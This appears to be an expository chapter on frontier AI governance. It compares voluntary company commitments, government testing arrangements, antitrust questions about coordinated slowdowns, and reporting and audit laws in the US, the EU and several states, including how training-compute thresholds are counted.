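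In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), Bengio, Hinton and 22 co-authors asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to get access to advanced models before release. Until laws were ready, they wanted companies to make "if-then commitments", stating which safety measures they would take if a model turned out to have a particular dangerous ability. Independent experts would scrutinise these commitments. The idea suits a race better than a general pause does, because a company gives up nothing until the dangerous ability appears. Its weakness is that the company usually runs the test for that ability itself.

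In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November, governments including China's agreed that many AI risks are international and that developers of frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability on their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities.

Developers could follow that wording without doing much. It covers only their plans, and a company could publish an excellent plan and then ignore it. The governments did not say whether the public or only officials should receive the information, and a developer could cite "context-appropriate" to withhold almost anything. The United States and China were unlikely to both sign a much stricter text.

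### The White House commitments

By then the companies had already made several sets of promises.

| Arrangement of 2023 | Who promised | To whom | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July and September) | 15 companies | The US government and the public | Nobody in particular |
| Frontier Model Forum (July) | Four companies | One another | The members |
| G7 code of conduct (October) | No fixed list of companies | The G7 governments | Nobody until 2025 |
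| Safety policies for Bletchley (October) | The developers that Britain asked | The British government and the public | Anyone, but only from what companies published |
| Testing agreement at Bletchley (November) | Leading developers | A group of governments | Government testers, if a company let them in |

The White House commitments were the most detailed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe eight promises. Companies would have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. They would share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and could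 not do. They would also study risks to society and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Seven companies signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and any others already released, so it did not apply to the products people were using. For the September signatories, most of which were well behind the frontier, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than each company's own best existing model.

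The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House did not appoint anyone to monitor compliance, and only the promise of public reporting committed companies to publishing anything. The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order because nobody formally withdrew them.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the G7 code

As one of the White House promises, each company agreed to set up or join a body for sharing safety information and standards. Five days later, four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum, which planned to share what it learned with governments and academics. In October the four companies and several charitable donors put more than $10 million into a research fund. That was a useful amount for university researchers, but it was tiny beside the companies' own AI research budgets and far below the third of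 those budgets that Bengio and his co-authors requested the same month.

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum decided who could join, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. This is probably the closest the 2023 arrangements came to dealing with shared dangers, but outsiders can't tell how much the members have told one another.

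The G7 code, which grew out of the group's Hiroshima summit, lists 11 actions for organisations that build advanced AI. Several repeat the White House promises, including public reports on a model's limits and protection of its weights. But as Wang and colleagues point out, companies did not sign the code as they had signed some national commitments, so at first nobody could tell who had agreed to follow it. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) began collecting and publishing companies' own accounts of what they were doing. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not inspect the companies to verify their accounts.

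### Safety policies and government testing at Bletchley

Before the summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and released its own list of good practices for comparison. The policies varied a lot. Anthropic's described levels of danger and the precautions each would require, much as an if-then commitment does, while others mainly described work already under way. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. They promised to publish frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

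On the last day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to do this work. The agreement came closer than any other arrangement of 2023 to letting an outside party check whether a company's statements were true. But it had no legal force, and the participants had not settled what access the testers would get or how long before release they would get it.

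The results came slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of the main developers, only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to access before release. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that allowed the American institute to examine their models directly. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, when Britain's became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

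### How far companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored 16 companies on all of them. They used only evidence that the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The pairs who scored the transparency index in 2023 had agreed more often. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement in their own study on the vagueness of the promises.

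The average score was 53%, and no company satisfied every indicator.

| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member at end of 2024 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53.3% |
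| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50.0% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13.3% |

The Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The July signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September signatories. These two findings largely overlap, because the July group was the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored no better than the weaker September signatories. Signing early evidently did little by itself. Forum membership might have helped, since the Forum published guidance on meeting such commitments, but its members were also large companies with the staff to write safety documents.

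Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 earned no points for it, and the average score was 17%. The study's results section gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, and Amazon and Google can have earned only one each, for a total of eight points out of 48, or 16.7%.

A low score for protecting model weights may mean only that a company kept its security arrangements private, which may be sensible. The promise may also have been poorly targeted, because the White House asked for the same protection from companies that trained few models of their own. The second-lowest average, 34.4% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, is harder to excuse, because a reward can't attract reports if nobody has heard of it.

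Some high scores are equally misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% for marking AI-made sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and the researchers generally gave those companies the points anyway. Such a company could get four of the 30 points without doing anything. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

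All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the American safety institute. Nine had shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and they were also the only two whose red-teaming covered all the risks on the White House list.

The study measures what companies could show, and they may have done more. It also cannot establish that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have advertised those in any case. In July 2024, MIT Technology Review had asked the seven original signatories about their progress and received six replies. It too found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting.

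### Objections to voluntary promises

A company that broke one of these promises faced no penalty. In the payoff table, its only loss was embarrassment, and only if somebody found out. American law lets the FTC act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can do harm if it gives the false impression that a company has changed.

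Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and individuals wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling it a missed opportunity and saying it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. A few civil society organisations attended, but they had no part in the testing agreement between governments and companies. The White House had negotiated its commitments with the companies that were expected to keep them, and only those companies could sign.

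This gave large developers a privileged position. They helped decide what a responsible company does, then published guidance through the Forum on how to do it. A legislator looking for a model to copy would find theirs first. The arrangement had a practical justification, because officials needed information that only the companies had. But they had no independent way to find out which subjects the companies had left off the list.

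The best argument for the voluntary approach is its speed. Seven companies accepted the White House terms in July 2023, while the EU AI Act's duties for developers of foundation models did not apply until August 2025. Voluntary commitments also let companies try different methods before legislators make one compulsory. Wang and colleagues recommended changing such commitments rather than abandoning them. Each should set a specific goal, specify the evidence that would prove it met, and apply only to companies able to meet it. Companies should also have to publish a progress report, perhaps after six months.

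### When cooperation breaks competition law

An effective agreement between developers to slow down might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law since 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A company that loses a private lawsuit may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

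Much safety cooperation carries little risk under these rules. For example, two developers can tell each other about a trick for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot without depriving customers of anything. Agreeing to delay new models by six months is risky, because customers would have to wait for a better product and neither company would need to fear losing them to the other. Exchanging release dates or costs is also risky, because rivals can use such information to avoid competing.

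A good motive may not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, and only Congress could make an exception on that ground. Judges also have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of a years-long agreement not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

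The question became urgent in September 2026, when several developers were calling for slower frontier development. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, which is official permission to do what competition law might forbid, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements in favour of slowing down do not prove an agreement, since each company could have reached the same view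 alone. But such a lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the subject with rivals at all.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Two senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, had already proposed an exemption in a bill introduced on 23 July 2026. The press release from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. Existing law lets companies share information about cyber threats, and the senators wanted similar protection for risks specific to AI, including distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Google, conservative think tanks and several groups that campaign on AI safety supported the bill.

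Beyond espionage, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers the theft or misuse of AI by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, and systems that escape human control. It also covers AI that improves itself in ways likely to lead to any of these.

Under the exemption, companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed risk without telling anyone. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, without waiting for approval, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The press release mentions coordinated defences but not agreed delays, although such delays are the part of the bill most relevant to the problem in the payoff table.

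Several conditions keep the exemption narrow. All but an insubstantial part of the cooperation must be solely for reducing the risk. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the listed risks overall. A government might try to use this power if it believed a delay would help China overtake American developers.

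According to the press release, the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but in the text that list limits only the exchange of information. Agreements to delay need only meet the exclusive-purpose condition, which would probably rule out the same abuses but leave more for a court to decide. The notices would also be secret, and the department could use them only to decide whether to seek a court order. The bill would therefore inform the department but not the public, and customers might never learn why a product was late.

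An exemption would permit an agreement without making anyone keep it. It might still help, because the companies could then write a contract with penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from hurrying. At present, a court might refuse to enforce such a contract and also order the companies to pay damages.

Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which the administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked both for more safety regulation and for permission to agree limits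 among themselves, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

The two requests are less contradictory than Ferguson suggested, because a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to welcome either a law or a contract that binds everyone. But the same company would also profit from an agreement that protected its lead. Outsiders could not tell these motives apart, which is a good argument for placing the burden of proof on the company.

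Many competition lawyers thought an exemption unnecessary. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies implied. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts and published their answers anonymously. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One suggestion was the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Such a letter is quicker than an act of Congress and easier to withdraw, but it would not stop a private lawsuit like the one brought in September.

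### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration obtained its own set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Musk for xAI, by then part of his company SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the original promises in 2023, did not sign this one.

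| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15, and Apple from 2024 | 6 |
| Main promises | Red-teaming, information sharing, security, public reports, research | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a committee of the board |
| Who checks | Nobody appointed | An auditor that works with each company |
| Who receives the findings | The public, for one promise in eight; governments and other companies for some risks | The board's committee |
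| Deadlines | None for particular steps | 31 December for auditors; January for control standards and board reviews |
| Penalty | None | None announced |

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An independent external auditor would assess whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would then consider both the internal and external auditors' reports. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to.

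The accord makes an important improvement on the 2023 commitments by assigning the checking to someone outside the company. In December the White House also gave the six companies until the end of the month to engage their auditors, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadline makes it easy to see whether a company has failed to engage an auditor on time.

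In other respects the accord promises less. The 2023 signatories agreed to publish reports on their models and to share information about dangers with governments and one another. The 2026 steps described by Duball and by Rugaber and colleagues include neither. An auditor may report serious faults to a board that has strong reasons to keep them secret. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to published standards and answer to a regulator that can punish them for approving false accounts.

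Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". He planned to consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Alex Pascal, the director of a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

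The accord does little about that race. It contains no reported promise to slow down, and a company that spends longer on its audit still loses customers to one that hurries. On the day he signed it, Trump described AI as a contest with China in which there would be no second place.

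## Reporting duties and outside inspection

The auditors in the White House accord report to the companies that hire them, so the government learns only what those companies choose to pass on. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had proposed that governments require companies by law to provide such information. They argued that a regulator that does not know who is building which models may aim its rules at the wrong companies or write rules that achieve nothing. They thought governments could start collecting information immediately, before deciding whether frontier models needed licences.

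### Ways of informing a regulator

Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration, mandatory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers, and left most of the details to legislators.

Under registration, a developer notifies an authority that it is training, or plans to train, a specified kind of model. The paper describes the American rules on dangerous germs and toxins, under which most people who possess, use or transfer anything on an official list must register, and the government keeps a database of who holds what. The paper does not set out a procedure for AI, but the trigger could be a planned training run above a certain size. Once officials know who the developers are, they can ask further questions or send inspectors. A register fails if dangerous models fall outside the trigger, or if a developer does not report and nobody else notices the training run.

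Mandatory reporting requires a developer to send specified information at regular intervals or after a particular event. Publicly traded American companies have filed annual and quarterly financial reports under a law of 1934. An AI developer might have to describe its models, how it built them and any accident above a certain severity. Officials could use the reports to compare companies, warn other developers or open an investigation. But the company writes the report, so it can leave out whatever officials don't know to ask about. The secrets officials collect can also leak. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised regulators to request only what they clearly need, limit how long they keep it and show it to few people.

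In an audit, the regulator or an outside firm checks the developer against an established standard for safety and risk management. Audits might take place on a fixed schedule or after a suspicious report. The regulator may need legal powers to order the audit, demand documents and visit offices, and it can use the findings to require changes or impose a penalty. Audits work badly without an agreed standard, and in 2023 there was none for frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the available tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage.

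Whistleblower protection covers employees who give a government authority safety information that their employer has left out of its reports. Employees decide when to speak, and their tips can show inspectors where to look. The law limits the employer's power to retaliate, but employees will still keep quiet if they have too much to lose. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

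The authority must also be able to act on what it learns. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that it could publish the names of offenders, as financial regulators do, fine them, or, in the worst cases, keep them out of the market.

### The American executive order

Biden's order of October 2023 turned the reporting part of this plan into policy. Section 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or had shown an intention to do so. Until the secretary chose a better test, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anderljung and colleagues had used the same number as an example in an appendix, estimating that this much computing would cost about $100 million or more. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as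 DNA, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report their red-teaming results. Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, these had to cover any tests of whether the model could make biological weapons easier to acquire, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events, or copy itself.

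The order also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total power. A large cluster meant one in a single data centre, with fast links between its machines, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, it would reach the threshold for models in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

At 40% of peak speed, roughly what Meta achieved with Llama 2, training a covered model would take about 29 days. So officials could have seen from the list of clusters who was able to train one within a month, even if no developer had reported such a model.

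The order did not provide for publishing the reports or for stopping a model that did badly in its tests. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the reporting requirements applied only to systems more advanced than any that then existed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations appeared a few weeks later.

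Trump's less demanding order of June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability, rather than a compute threshold, to decide which models qualify. The Service warned that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. The federal government can evidently act against a particular model, but no general duty requires developers to tell it which models exist.

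### The European Union's duties

The EU AI Act is a statute, so no single official can revoke it. It applies to any company that offers a "general-purpose AI model" in the EU, wherever the company is based. The term means roughly the same as "foundation model", the term used in this debate.

The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, normally treats a model as general-purpose in its guidelines on these duties if the model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can produce text, speech, images or video. The exceptions are models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Llama 2, trained with about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, would exceed this threshold. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary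 of the training data.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks to health, security, basic rights or society that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Smaller models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, but models with systemic risk are not.

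A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they begin. They must state it to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it. None of the ten companies in the 2023 transparency index had published this figure. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the public doesn't see the notifications.

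A developer may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results. It is also strongly advised to include details such as the number of parameters. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

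Most of the companies concerned have signed a code of practice, published in July 2025, which sets out specific ways to meet these duties. Meta refused to sign it. Under the code, developers generally have to let qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, and they must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has the same duties and must persuade the Commission that its own methods of meeting them are adequate.

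The duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

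The European Commission said that its AI Office, which supervises developers, would first hold technical discussions with companies and use these powers if those were not enough. The office may have too few staff to do much more than this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, did not delay these powers.

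### From a federal bill to state laws

In December 2023 two members of the US House of Representatives, Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer, introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. The bill would have required the FTC to write rules on what developers must disclose to the agency and the public about training data, limitations and computing power. The rules would have applied to models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. They would therefore have covered popular models far from the frontier, but not a dangerous model that its developer did not release. According to Wan and colleagues, the bill drew on the 2023 transparency index. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

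California was the first state to act. In 2024 its governor vetoed a bill that would have required annual outside audits, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a weaker bill without that requirement. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

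A developer that learns of a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can sue over them. The law's whistleblower protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on ordinary employment law.

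New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also comes closest to the registration that Anderljung and colleagues suggested. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large frontier developers ahead of the law's start in January 2027.

| Measure | Who is covered | Who receives the information | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
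|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data; owners of large clusters | Commerce Department | None in the order; $10,000 or a year in prison under the underlying law | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (December 2023) | Providers of widely used foundation models | FTC and the public | Penalties for unfair or deceptive business practices | Expired in January 2025 |
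| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Developers of models presumed to be among the most advanced, above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
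| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with more than $500 million in revenue | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

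These state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them with a federal statute. The fines are also small. A company earning $30 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes, so California's $1 million penalty is likely to matter more for the publicity than for the money.

### What counts as training compute

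A developer can estimate which of these laws apply with the formula used earlier for Llama 2. Suppose it trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times 10^{12} \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{25}$$

The result is nine times the EU threshold but 10% below the American one. The developer would have to notify the Commission. It would not have had to report under the compute threshold in Biden's order, and SB 53 would not apply.

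Training rarely ends with pretraining, and developers now use a lot of compute for the reinforcement learning that follows. If the developer in the example uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for it, the total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁶. Whether the model has crossed the American threshold depends on whether the law counts reinforcement learning.

| Who does the further training | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 53 |
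|---|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Counts; still the same model, with the same duties | No rule in the order's reporting section | Counts; now a frontier model |
| Another company that has the weights | New duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute | No rule in the order's reporting section | Counts; apparently added to the original training |

In the EU, everything the developer does after the main training run starts belongs to the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the compute total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A smaller model can therefore cross the EU threshold after pretraining. With 100 billion parameters and the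 same 15 trillion tokens, pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and another 1.5 × 10²⁴ of fine-tuning would push the model over it.

California also counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. The wording seems to require a company that modifies another company's model to count the original training as well as its own. A company could therefore become a frontier developer by doing a small amount of extra training on a model just below 10²⁶, though the revenue limit would exempt most companies from the heaviest duties.

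In this case, the EU compares the extra training with the original. The second company's 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations are a sixth of the original 9 × 10²⁵, so it acquires no new duties. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, another law firm's briefing, explains that a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure must instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk. The second company would exceed that threshold and become responsible for the modified model, so its legal duties would depend on whether the original developer had kept its training compute secret.

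Anderljung and colleagues had foreseen a related problem, that someone could download an open-weight model below the threshold and continue training it until it exceeded the threshold. They suggested some minimal requirements for releasing the weights of models within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, those requirements would start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁴, and even the lower figure would have narrowly excluded Llama 2.

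### Capable models below the line

Anderljung and colleagues described the practical advantages of compute thresholds. A threshold is objective, a developer can apply it before training begins, and anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford the paperwork. But better methods can produce a very capable model that falls below the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 is below the EU threshold, while the much weaker GPT-4 is above it. The Commission could still classify Kimi K2.5 as risky, but only after someone assessed it.

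In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that this problem would get worse as developers relied less on ever larger pretraining runs and more on "reasoning", in which a model does extra computing while it answers. He thought the Act's wording on training compute would have to be "stretched quite far" to capture the real source of such a model's abilities. The Commission's guidelines have since broadened the reading in part, by counting reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason but not the computing it does for each user afterwards. Caputo also expected that regulators would in practice watch a few well-known companies, an approach that would stop working if many more companies reached the frontier.

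It isn't obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it automatically as algorithms improve, as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. This makes sense if the purpose is to catch any model above a fixed level of danger. But the EU defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so there is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. A model that just crosses 10²⁵ today may be years behind the most advanced ones and still be able to help someone attack a hospital's computers.

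### What an auditor needs

A compute threshold only identifies which models to examine more closely. Anderljung and colleagues describe what outside testers need to examine them properly.

Testers need practical experience with the latest models, because drawing out a hidden ability still depends partly on judgment. They also need more access than an ordinary customer has. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the information or its safeguards are blocking the answer, and a criminal may later find a way around those safeguards. A version without them would help the tester tell which is true. Testers must also try the model with the tools customers will use, such as web search or the ability to run code, since these can make it more capable.

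Outside auditors need time as much as access. OpenAI's outside experts had months to examine GPT-4 before its release, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days with some newer models. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a hurried audit could be worse than none because it gives false assurance. Developers also keep changing models after release, so auditors need a quick way to examine an update before customers get it.

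Independence is harder to arrange, because an auditor who depends on one developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the results to go to a regulator or the public, which would at least let others notice if an auditor overlooked too much. The Congressional Research Service observed that the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute did not provide for public results. Other frontier developers had not signed such agreements.

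Schuett and colleagues argued that both government inspectors and outside auditors should watch developers closely, because regulators had limited expertise and access to information. They thought it would be easier for regulators to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate than to write detailed rules for everyone in advance. They recommended starting with broad legal principles and making the rules more specific as regulators learned. Auditors have less to measure against when the principles are broad, so this approach needs more capable auditors, at least at first.

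### The survey of 51 experts

Supporters of outside inspection often cite *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), a survey led by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. It asked people whether they agreed with a list of statements about what "AGI labs", the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, should do. Anderljung and colleagues reported these results:

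| AGI labs should ... | Somewhat or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits and red-teaming | 98% |
| Increase outside scrutiny as models become more capable | 94% |
| Commission third-party governance audits | 87% |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 84% |

A model audit examines what the AI system can do, and a governance audit examines how the company makes decisions about it. Among 51 respondents, 98% agreement means that only one did not agree. Agreement this strong is unusual, and it partly reflects who took part. The researchers invited 92 people they considered leading experts, from AGI developers, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They were not a random sample of AI researchers or the public, and people who cared about safety practices had more reason to answer.

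The survey and the regulatory proposals were not independent either, because Schuett and Anderljung worked on both and both drew on people at the leading developers. The survey result is still informative, because employees had little to gain by endorsing inspections of their own companies. It shows that by 2023 outside testing was uncontroversial among AI safety specialists, including some whose work the auditors would examine.

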